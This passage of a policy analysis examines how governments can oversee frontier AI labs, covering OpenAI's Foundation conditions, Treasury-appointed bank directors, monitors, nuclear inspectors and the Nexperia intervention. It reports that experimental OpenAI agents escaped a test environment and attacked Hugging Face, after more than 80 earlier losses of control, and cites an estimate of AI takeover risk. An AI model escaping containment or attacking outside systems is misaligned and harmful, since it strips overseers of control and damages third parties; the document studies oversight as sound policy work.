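When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's board could dismiss the company's board, but the two had almost the same members, so the directors would mostly have been dismissing themselves. In another sign of the overlap, a lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed California's memorandum for the nonprofit.

The attorneys general only slightly reduced the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. Kolter had to stay off the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director had to be off it too. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

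The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He observes the company's board but has no seat on it, so his appointment met Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California's condition instead calls for a "current" Foundation director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that meant one of the directors serving in October 2025 would leave the company's board. OpenAI also described a director who would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was a new director, so his appointment did not by itself take anyone off the company's board. Bonta has not publicly objected.

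Christiano has the expertise that critics wanted. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later evaluated models for the US government. He is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. But the Foundation chose him, and he does not represent the federal government or either state.

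Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, and that he said AI labs should "stop that right now", referring to their work on algorithms. He can argue for that view in the committee, but the power to halt a release belongs to the committee as a whole.

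Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had proposed that OpenAI lose its nonprofit status and that whoever took control pay a premium to a separate charity, as Johnson reported for CalMatters. The charity would have had money and independence, but no power over releases.

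Weissman overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgment by firing Sam Altman. But the outcome does little to support the case for the Foundation. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), the directors harmed both the investors and the mission, because Altman returned and the board members most concerned about safety left.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit scholar, prefers the final terms to earlier proposals but worries about the overlapping boards. She also told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself because the law requires it to publish so little. The attorneys general required the company to report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, but did not require it to publish the committee's decisions or the reasons for them.

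Bonta defended the outcome in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would come first. Jennings likewise said the terms put safety and security first.

### What the attorneys general can do themselves

The Foundation's committee has the power to halt a release, and neither attorney general can use that power. For most decisions, the attorneys general have only the right to be told about a plan, ask questions and go to court.

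| Decision | Who makes it | What the attorneys general get beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The chief executive, unless the committee stops it | No specific notice |
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation | No specific notice |
| Changing the committee's authority | The Foundation | Advance notice of material changes |
| Changing control of the company, its mission or the Foundation's right to appoint directors | The company, with the Foundation's consent | 21 days' written notice to California; Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes |
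| Moving either headquarters out of California | OpenAI | 21 days' written notice to California |

The 21 days begin only once California has all the material facts. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for their reasonable cost. If he objects to the plan, he has time to negotiate or seek a court order, but the memorandum does not give him the power to refuse consent that the holder of US Steel's golden share has.

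Between such events, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" for these meetings. This wording is broad enough to cover information about a dangerous model, but it does not specify which documents OpenAI must hand over or how quickly it must report an accident.

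### Enforcing the conditions

If OpenAI broke the memorandum, Bonta could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, for example by restoring a power it had taken from the safety committee. The memorandum sets no fines. It has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, which makes it more durable than most legal settlements.

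Bonta also reserved his other rights and made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could reopen the matter. But the restructuring would be hard to undo once investors had bought shares under the new structure.

An attorney general can also use charity law against the Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain thinks this would cover directors who failed to remove company directors undermining the mission, or committee members who allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such cases would be hard to prove because courts tend to defer to directors who act carefully and in good faith, so showing that a release had turned out badly would not be enough. The group therefore wants the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons for each important decision.

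The Foundation's finances might make such a case more plausible. Besides its stake, it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's judgment about releases.

Users, employees and advocacy groups are not parties to the memorandum, and members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Any of them can complain to the attorneys general, who decide whether to act. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But both attorneys general are elected, and their successors might take less interest in OpenAI.

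### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November.

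The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

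OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. Neither depends on OpenAI's charitable status, and the complaint does not list charity law or the 2025 memorandum among its legal grounds. The memorandum would have been an awkward basis for the case because it specifies who oversees safety but sets no standard for containing a model during tests. The unfair competition law also allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against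 each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but counting every misled user could make them far larger. The court order Bonta is seeking probably matters more, since it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

The case suggests that the memorandum's information rights were weak in practice. They had been in force for almost nine months when the attack began, yet Bonta resorted to subpoenas. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered these mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the suit, but a clearer duty to report accidents would have reduced the room for disagreement.

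The attack also shows a limit of the safety committee. The committee had authority over testing as well as releases, so it could have demanded stronger containment in advance. But OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. If management did not know, Kolter would not have found out from the board papers he had a right to see.

There is no public sign that the committee has ever used its power to halt a release. It may have obtained changes privately before a halt became necessary, or it may have approved whatever management proposed.

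### OpenAI's planned stock market listing

Neither attorney general has announced any change to the conditions for OpenAI's planned listing. An ordinary share sale would not need 21 days' notice to California unless it changed control of the company or weakened the Foundation's rights. It could still reduce the Foundation's percentage of the stock and make it easier for other stockholders to remove directors.

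During the restructuring, OpenAI gave up an earlier commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI. The Foundation now has only its safety powers and its control over board seats. Not For Private Gain expressed disappointment but acknowledged that the old promise might have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

### Labs without a charity

Attorneys general could not use charity law to obtain the same conditions at Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic, because no charity controls those companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks a little like OpenAI's Foundation, but Anthropic's founders, staff and trustees could probably weaken the trust by agreement among themselves, without a state official's consent.

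Attorneys general can still use their ordinary powers against any of these companies. In January 2026 Bonta sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). States with no role in OpenAI's restructuring have also acted against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman over alleged deception about ChatGPT's risks (Florida Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

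These laws let a state respond to deception or harm, and a settlement might require a company to accept a monitor or create a new board committee. But they do not entitle an attorney general to advance notice when Google reorganises DeepMind or Anthropic changes who elects its directors.

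## Board seats triggered by a failure, as in the US bank rescues

A government can hold a right to intervene that takes effect only if a company breaks a commitment, unlike the conditions that California and Delaware set for OpenAI, which apply however well the company behaves. In the 2008 bank rescue, US banks that took public money kept control of their boards, but the Treasury could appoint up to two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends.

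### The terms of the rescue

The Capital Purchase Program was the first and largest part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress approved in October 2008 to stabilise the financial system. GAO's *Capital Purchase Program* (2013) puts the total investment at almost $205 billion in 707 banks. Most of the banks gave the Treasury preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before ordinary stockholders receive anything and usually carries no right to vote for directors. The dividend was 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, so a bank that received $40 million owed $500,000 a quarter for the first five years.

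A bank's board could lawfully decide not to pay, but the consequences grew with the number of missed payments.

| Missed payments | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The bank cannot pay dividends to its ordinary stockholders |
| 3 | The Treasury monitors the bank more closely |
| 5 | The Treasury can ask to send an observer to board meetings, and the bank can refuse |
| 6 | The Treasury can appoint up to two directors |

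According to Mondaq's *US Treasury Department's Capital Purchase Program*, the six missed payments did not have to be consecutive, so a bank could not reset the count by paying one dividend. Most banks could end the Treasury's right only by paying all the dividends they owed. Banks with a different kind of preferred stock had to make four dividend payments in a row.

The Treasury seems to have given the clause little thought when writing it. Mondaq's *The TARP Capital Purchase Program* compares it to a standard New York Stock Exchange rule for preferred stock. *The Carrot and the Stick*, by Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, reports that Treasury officials said they had followed industry practice, and had to invent a way of choosing directors once the first banks had missed enough dividends to trigger the clause. The first dividends fell due in February 2009, so a bank that paid none missed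 its sixth in May 2010. The first three directors joined their boards 14 months later, in July 2011.

### Who joined the boards

Before appointing directors to a bank's board, the Treasury asked the bank to accept a Treasury employee as an observer. What observers learned helped the Treasury decide whether a bank would benefit from new directors. The Treasury withdrew its observer once it had appointed a director. By April 2013, 48 banks had accepted an observer and 12 had refused, according to Tor and Stovall in *SNL Report*. Saigon National Bank, in California, had missed all 17 of its payments and still refused an observer. The Treasury had little money in the bank and never appointed a director to its board.

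To find directors, the Treasury hired executive search firms and chose from their lists. The Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the department would start with banks in which it had invested more than $25 million, and would also consider how much a new director could contribute and whether it could find a suitable person. The directors were not government employees, and the banks paid them. They owed stockholders the same duties as the other directors did and could not make the bank pay its dividend. Outside directors at cleared contractors, by contrast, have a duty to US national security.

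Most of the appointees had worked in banking for more than 20 years, and some were former regulators or banking lawyers. Only one had previously worked with the bank's chief executive. In the working paper version of their study, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021) found committee records for 19 of the directors. Fourteen of them sat on at least one board committee, most often the audit committee, where they could examine the accounts closely.

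The Treasury rarely used its right to appoint directors. It made 26 appointments, at 16 of the 162 banks that ever reached six missed payments. Bank size was the only characteristic that consistently predicted an appointment.

### Why so many banks stopped at five

In the published study, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024) asked whether banks tried to avoid these directors, and how banks fared once they had them. They combined the Treasury's monthly dividend reports with the banks' financial accounts. The final sample covers 572 banks (569 in the working paper) from May 2009 to October 2019. Of the 572, 195 missed at least one payment.

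The researchers counted how many missed payments each bank had outstanding at the end of each quarter. There were 3.4% fewer cases of five missed payments than of four, but 24% fewer cases of six than of five (133 against 176). A bank's finances are unlikely to change abruptly between its fifth and sixth missed payments, but the sixth gave the Treasury the right to appoint directors. No other penalty in the programme began at that point.

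The same break appears in the next quarter's payments. A bank's backlog grows by one if it misses a payment, stays the same if it pays, and shrinks if it also pays off earlier missed payments. Mücke and colleagues found that the backlog grew in the next quarter by an average of 0.77 to 0.80 for banks with one to three missed payments, 0.64 for banks with four, 0.42 for banks with five, and 0.77 for banks with six. The break remained when the researchers controlled for size, profitability, capital and bad loans.

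They explain this with a simple model of a manager who enjoys running the bank without government directors and loses that benefit for good at the sixth missed payment. Effort makes it more likely that the bank can pay, but effort is costly to the manager. With *n* missed payments, the manager's best level of effort is

*e* = β(*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₊₁) / *k*

where *V*ₙ is how much the manager values the job with *n* missed payments, β is the weight given to the future, and *k* is the cost of effort. One more missed payment costs the manager more as the limit gets closer, so effort is greatest just below it. After the sixth, the manager has nothing left to lose and stops trying.

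The Treasury's right to request an observer after five missed payments might instead explain why some banks made a special effort to pay at that point. But the observer could stay after the sixth missed payment, when banks went back to missing payments at the old rate. Some missed payments were also not the bank's choice. GAO notes that regulators could forbid a weak bank to pay dividends in order to preserve its capital. That would explain why many banks missed more than six payments despite the threat, but not why others made a special effort to pay after missing five.

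There is also some evidence from 2013, when the Treasury announced that it would stop appointing directors. Pezone, one of the four economists, reports in a summary of the study that banks with fewer than six missed payments then let their capital ratios fall. They had apparently been holding extra capital so that they could keep paying. (The Treasury did appoint two more directors, at Central Bancorp, in February 2014.)

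The economists' other test, based on Citigroup, is less convincing. Citigroup agreed in 2009 to reshape its board as part of a deal with the Treasury, and in October 2012 the new chairman forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Among banks where the Treasury could already appoint a director, two left the programme by buying back their shares in the two years before Pandit's departure, and 15 did so in the two years after. His removal may have frightened their managers, but the Treasury had not formally chosen Citigroup's directors, and banks were recovering from the crisis anyway.

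There is strong evidence that banks wanted to avoid the appointments. They tried to do so even though only about one in ten of the banks that missed at least six payments received a director.

### What happened after the directors arrived

The economists compared the performance of banks that received directors with that of similar banks in the programme that did not. They matched each bank with up to four others on revenue, capital, the ratio of loans to deposits, and whether it was publicly listed. They followed both groups from four years before the appointment to four years after. Twelve of the 16 banks had suitable matches, giving 56 banks in the working paper and 58 in the published version.

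Mücke and colleagues report these changes, relative to the matched banks:

| Measure | Change after a Treasury director joined |
|---|---|
| Bad loans as a share of all loans | Down 3.4 percentage points |
| Return on assets | Up 1.1 percentage points |
| Return on equity | Up 14 percentage points |
| Capital ratios | No clear change |
| Chief executive's pay | Down about 25% |
| Turnover of chief executives | No clear change |

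The banks also manipulated their earnings less, judging by the amounts they set aside for bad loans. Lower pay and less freedom to adjust the accounts may explain why managers disliked the directors even as the banks improved.

Stockholders seem to have liked the appointees better. Sixteen of the 26 were still on the board at least a year after their bank had left the programme, when it was free to replace them. This makes it less likely that the banks improved only because their managers were desperate to get rid of them.

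### How far the result can be trusted

The Treasury did not choose banks at random, so the improvement might have happened without the new directors. Mücke and colleagues tested for this. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments. When they compared the banks that got new directors only with others that had missed six payments, bad loans still fell and profits still rose, though the change in earnings manipulation was no longer statistically significant. Matching the banks on their earlier performance gave similar results.

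These checks cannot remove the problem entirely. The Treasury said it would consider how much a new director could contribute, judging partly from its observers' private reports. The economists had not seen those reports, so they could not match banks on readiness to improve if the Treasury had selected for it. Their comparison also left out First Banks and Anchor Bancorp, which both had Treasury directors. Tor and Stovall reported in 2013 that both banks had tried and failed to raise capital, so including them might have made the average improvement smaller.

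Mücke and colleagues later became more cautious. In their 2021 abstract, they wrote that the appointments "led to" better performance, lower pay and higher stock market valuations. In the published article's abstract, they wrote "associated with" instead and no longer mentioned valuations. Pezone says they cannot make a definitive causal claim but that the directors are unlikely to have destroyed value, which is a reasonable reading of results from 12 banks.

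The result is even harder to apply to a frontier lab. The Treasury's directors wanted sound loans and honest accounts, which stockholders also want. A director who joins a lab's board to improve safety may argue for delaying a profitable model, and stockholders may then side with management. The bank study gives no reason to expect that profits would rise or that stockholders would welcome the director in that case. It does suggest that the threat of appointing such a director could change a lab's behaviour, perhaps more than it changed the banks', since the lab's stockholders as well as its managers would want to avoid the appointment.

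### Defining the event at a frontier lab

A missed dividend is an unusually good trigger because each payment has a date and an amount, and the Treasury knew whether it had received the money. An "unsafe model" or "a serious loss of control" would be a much worse trigger, because the lab and the government could argue for months about whether it had happened. A clause triggered by "serious" incidents would need a definition that made clear, for example, which of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control during testing counted.

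The clause should also penalise failing to report an incident, not the incident itself. If every accident could open a board seat, staff would have a strong reason to hide accidents. Suppose the lab has to report within 72 hours, as New York's law will require, whenever an AI agent enters an outside computer system without permission. An engineer's alert records such an intrusion at 10 a.m. on 2 March, so the report is due by 10 a.m. on 5 March. If the government receives it on 20 March, an independent examiner only needs to confirm what happened and compare the time of the alert with the time the report arrived.

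This works only if someone at the lab notices the intrusion, and OpenAI says nobody did during the Hugging Face attack. If the deadline ran only from when the lab discovered it, a lab with poor monitoring would rarely miss the deadline. The clause could require the lab to keep logs that staff cannot alter, and count the deadline from when the lab's systems first recorded the intrusion. That would be harsher on an honest lab that overlooked an alert, so the examiner might give only a warning the first time.

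An audit could provide a second trigger. An auditor chosen by the lab, as under the White House accord, might hesitate to issue a finding that would put a government-appointed director on its client's board. It would be better for the government to assign the auditor, or at least approve the lab's choice.

| Event | Proof | How a lab could stop just short | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late incident report | The first alert and the time the government received the report | File a nearly empty report on time, or label the incident minor | A list of required contents; the examiner can reclassify the incident |
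| Failed audit | A yes-or-no finding on a specific control, such as whether staff can copy model weights alone | Tighten the control for the week of the audit, or press for a milder grade | Unannounced tests; no middle grades |
| Missing audit | No signed report by the due date | Give the auditor too little access to find anything | Treat refused access as a missing report |

A bank that paid up after missing five dividends avoided the trigger, but the Treasury still got the money it wanted. A lab that files an empty report on time also avoids the trigger, but gives the government no useful information. The required contents therefore matter as much as the deadline, and might include the affected systems, the model involved, the relevant logs and what the lab has done to prevent a repeat.

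For less serious failures, the count could work much as it did for the banks. One late report might bring closer monitoring, a second might bring an observer whom the lab could not refuse, and a third within two years might bring a director. The lab could clear its record by filing complete reports on time for four consecutive quarters. A lab with two late reports would probably be very careful to avoid a third, but it might take more risks once its record was clear. Deliberately hiding a serious incident should trigger the board seat at once, since a lab could do great harm before it had failed three times.

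The designer also has to decide what happens after a failure triggers the board seat. Banks made less effort to pay once they had passed the limit, and some never caught up. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016) found 13 banks still behind in February 2016, by an average of 23 payments. At a lab, another failure could lead to a second director or a further audit, and a good record could end the appointment, so management would always have a reason to improve.

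The government would have to move faster than the Treasury did. In the 14 months between the first possible sixth missed payment and the first appointments, a lab could release several models. The government could keep a list of vetted candidates, and a rule could require it to appoint one within 30 days of the failure or explain in writing why it had not. The Treasury's freedom to choose among 162 banks saved it from filling hundreds of seats. That freedom would be less useful with only a handful of labs, and an official could use it to trade an appointment for an unrelated favour.

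The new director should also sit on the committee that oversees safety, as many of the Treasury's directors sat on audit committees. At OpenAI, that would mean a seat at the Foundation as well as on the company's board.

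## Observers, monitors and temporary administrators

Governments also use overseers who have no vote on a company's board. An observer attends board meetings, a monitor checks whether the company is keeping its promises to an agency, and a resident inspector works on site for the regulator. In an emergency, a government or a court can temporarily put someone in charge of a company while the owner keeps the shares.

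The overseers in this table leave management in charge. Facebook's privacy committee consists of directors, but it exists because an agency required it.

| Overseer | Legal source | What they can see | Power to stop a decision | Duration | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board observer | A contract with the company | Board papers and meetings, with exceptions | None | Set by the contract | Usually whoever sends the observer |
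| Facebook's privacy assessor | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order | Records, staff and the results of its own tests | None | 20 years | The company |
| Facebook's privacy committee | The same order | Briefings from management and the assessor | None over products; controls the removal of compliance officers | 20 years | The company |
| TD Bank's monitors | A plea agreement and a Treasury settlement | Records and staff | None directly; the bank must respond to recommendations | Three and four years | The bank |
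| Nuclear resident inspector | Federal law and the plant's licence | Almost anything an employee can see | None alone; the regulator can order a shutdown | As long as the plant operates | The operator, through fees to the regulator |

### Board observers

Investors in young companies often negotiate an observer's seat when their stake is too small for a directorship. The US National Venture Capital Association's model contract requires the company to invite the investor's representative to every board meeting and send them the same papers as the directors. The observer must keep the information confidential.

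The company can withhold papers from the observer or ask them to leave a meeting in certain cases, most importantly to protect legal privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with its lawyers out of court. A company can lose that protection if an outsider listens in, and an observer, unlike a director, may count as an outsider. The model contract also allows exclusion to protect trade secrets or avoid a conflict of interest.

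Under these exceptions, a government observer at a frontier lab would probably have to leave the room if the lab's lawyers told the board that a model had broken into someone else's computers. The lab could also justify the exclusion by pointing out that the government might sue it. A better contract would require the lab to record each exclusion and the reason for it. It could also require the lab to hand over test results and incident logs separately, since privilege protects communications between a lawyer and client but not the underlying facts.

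Observers normally owe the company no fiduciary duty because they have no power over its business. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in a 2019 securities case, *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals*, in which investors sought to hold two observers liable for misleading share-sale documents, as if they had been directors. The court refused because the observers could not vote, stockholders could not remove them, and they were loyal to the firm that had appointed them. The same differences explain why company law treats observers more lightly than directors. A contract can still add duties, and the model contract has optional wording that requires observers to act in a fiduciary manner with what they learn.

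An observer owes the company no duty and can openly work for a government agency, which can be useful to the government. The contract would need to let the observer report back to the agency, since ordinary confidentiality terms might forbid that. It should also prevent the company from refusing the observer. Twelve of the rescued banks refused when the Treasury asked to send one. Even with these terms, an observer learns only what reaches the board.

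### Monitors and committees imposed by order

Under the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which a court approved in 2020, an independent nominating committee chooses the members of Facebook's privacy committee. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new product, but the settlement lets management decide whether to launch it. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate risks personal penalties.

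The assessor examines Facebook's privacy programme every two years and reports to the committee every quarter. The FTC strengthened this role because its 2012 order had worked badly. Under that order, PricewaterhouseCoopers found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of users. The new assessor must do independent tests instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessing firm.

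In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found serious gaps in Facebook's privacy programme, and the agency proposed stricter terms. Meta disputed the accusations. The assessor seems to have been better than its predecessor at finding problems, but three years of oversight had not fixed them.

TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department also required it to have a monitor for three years, and the Treasury's financial crime unit required one for four. Under the Justice Department's usual terms, a company nominates candidates and the department chooses among them. The monitor interviews staff, tests controls and makes recommendations. The company must adopt each recommendation or propose another way to achieve the same aim, and the department can treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement.

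A government can also lose interest in a monitor it demanded. In March 2025 the Justice Department ended its monitorships at the mining and trading company Glencore early. Two months later the department told prosecutors to require monitors only when the benefits outweighed the cost and the burden on the business.

#### Whether monitors change conduct

Nobody knows how well corporate monitors work in general. GAO found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its settlements with companies, including those with monitors, achieved their aims. Monitors' reports are usually confidential, and prosecutors require monitors at companies that have already behaved badly, so fair comparisons are hard to find.

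The best evidence comes from a related job, auditing factory pollution. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to do this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment at 473 of these factories. Some kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements.

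The auditors the factories had chosen often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

The experiment is a reason to doubt the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each lab choose its own auditor, although pollution from a chimney is much easier to measure than the risk of a new AI model. A lab can pay for a monitor without choosing the monitor or setting the fee.

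At a frontier lab, a monitor would be most useful for checking specific promises, such as a promise to isolate testing environments from the internet. The lab would have to keep records and let the monitor run surprise tests. A monitoring post lasting two or three years could also attract specialists who would not take a permanent government job, though most people with the right skills have worked for a lab or hope to. Temporarily banning monitors from working for the lab they monitored would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also discourage candidates.

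### Inspectors who work at the site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally has at least two inspectors working full time at each American nuclear plant. It began placing these resident inspectors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The inspectors walk around the plant, watch tests, read maintenance records and talk to operators. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid the plant's staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC moves inspectors to other plants after some years to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

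The operator, not the inspectors, runs the reactor. If inspectors think it is unsafe, they contact their superiors, and the NRC can order the operator to shut it down. The NRC already has authority over the plant's licence, whereas a corporate monitor would have to persuade an agency or a court to act.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss a danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

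A resident inspector at a frontier lab could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, follow the internal incident-reporting channel and ask engineers how they keep an experimental agent contained. Most of this happens long before anything reaches the board. An inspector at OpenAI might not have noticed the Hugging Face attack as it happened, but could have learned without a subpoena about some of the more than 80 earlier losses of control.

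Recruiting inspectors would be harder than in nuclear power, where plant designs change little over decades and the NRC can train people for them. A lab's systems change within months, and labs pay researchers far more than the government does. Inspectors could work in small teams of one or two AI specialists and several people trained in security or accident investigation. The teams could call on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for difficult tests. They would need secure access to logs and results, but not a copy of the model's weights.

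### Temporary control without ownership

European governments have recently taken control of three foreign-owned industrial companies without buying their shares.

| Measure | Legal source | Access to information | What the overseer can stop or order | Duration | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch minister's order at Nexperia | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | Company must report transfers of production and knowledge between its sites | Minister can block or reverse decisions | One year at most; suspended after seven weeks | The company's normal business continues |
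| Amsterdam court's measures at Nexperia | Dutch company law | Everything a director can see | A director has the deciding vote; an administrator votes nearly all the shares | Until the court ends them | The company |
| British government's directions at British Steel | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Officials can demand information and enter sites | Minister can order the company to keep plants running, or take over their operation | No fixed end | Mostly the government |
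| Trusteeship over Rosneft's German companies | Energy law, then foreign trade law | That of a controlling owner | Regulator votes the shares, appoints managers and approves asset sales | Six months at a time; indefinite since February 2026 | The companies' running costs come from their own business |

#### The minister and the court at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it indirectly since 2019. Zhang Xuezheng was Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder.

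The United States restricted exports to Wingtech in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its list. The Dutch government acted the same day but said the decision was its own, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes.

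Vincent Karremans, the economic affairs minister, invoked a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used before. He accused Zhang of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign company. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, his order prohibited changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister could block or reverse harmful decisions while ordinary production continued. The order did not remove Zhang or affect Wingtech's votes.

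The next day, members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate Zhang's conduct. The law firm CMS says the court granted the first measures the same day. In rulings that October, the court suspended Zhang, appointed Guido Dierick as a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The administrator votes those shares, but Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns them. The court left Yuching one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and get information.

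In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* cites a mishandled conflict of interest and indications that Zhang had restricted European managers' powers and stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. It also states that the minister's order played no role in the ruling. The two interventions were legally separate but dealt with much of the same conduct and began a day apart.

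On 4 October 2025 China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished products. The head of the company's Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70% of its shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). European car production lines stalled for several weeks (DutchNews.nl, 2026). China relaxed the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, which the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes as a constructive response to China's goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell the minister about transfers of production or knowledge.

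The Dutch court's measures continued, and so did the conflict with Nexperia's Chinese units. Their managers sided with Wingtech, and the court could not force them to obey, although in principle whoever controls a parent company's shares can replace the managers of its subsidiaries. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. The officials appointed by the Dutch court now say that Wingtech controls the Chinese units.

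Nexperia is trying to replace the lost production with output from Malaysia and the Philippines and from other manufacturers. Its third-quarter revenue rose 9.3% from the previous quarter to $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is about 24% below its quarterly average for 2025, when total revenue was $2.04 billion. Nexperia also booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses, which Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) attributes to five subsidiaries. It has sued Wingtech, Zhang and its former Chinese unit for damages that it estimates at $2 billion.

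On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for a lasting solution. Breaching most of the obligations carries fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The court-appointed officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, reported by Wingtech, in which outside investors would take control of the business outside China and Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies. Wingtech calls this expropriation. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

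The Nexperia case shows that temporary measures can last a long time. The minister's order lasted seven weeks, but the court's provisional measures have lasted more than a year. Nexperia might have lost technology or customers even if nobody had intervened, so the intervention may not have caused all the damage.

#### British Steel

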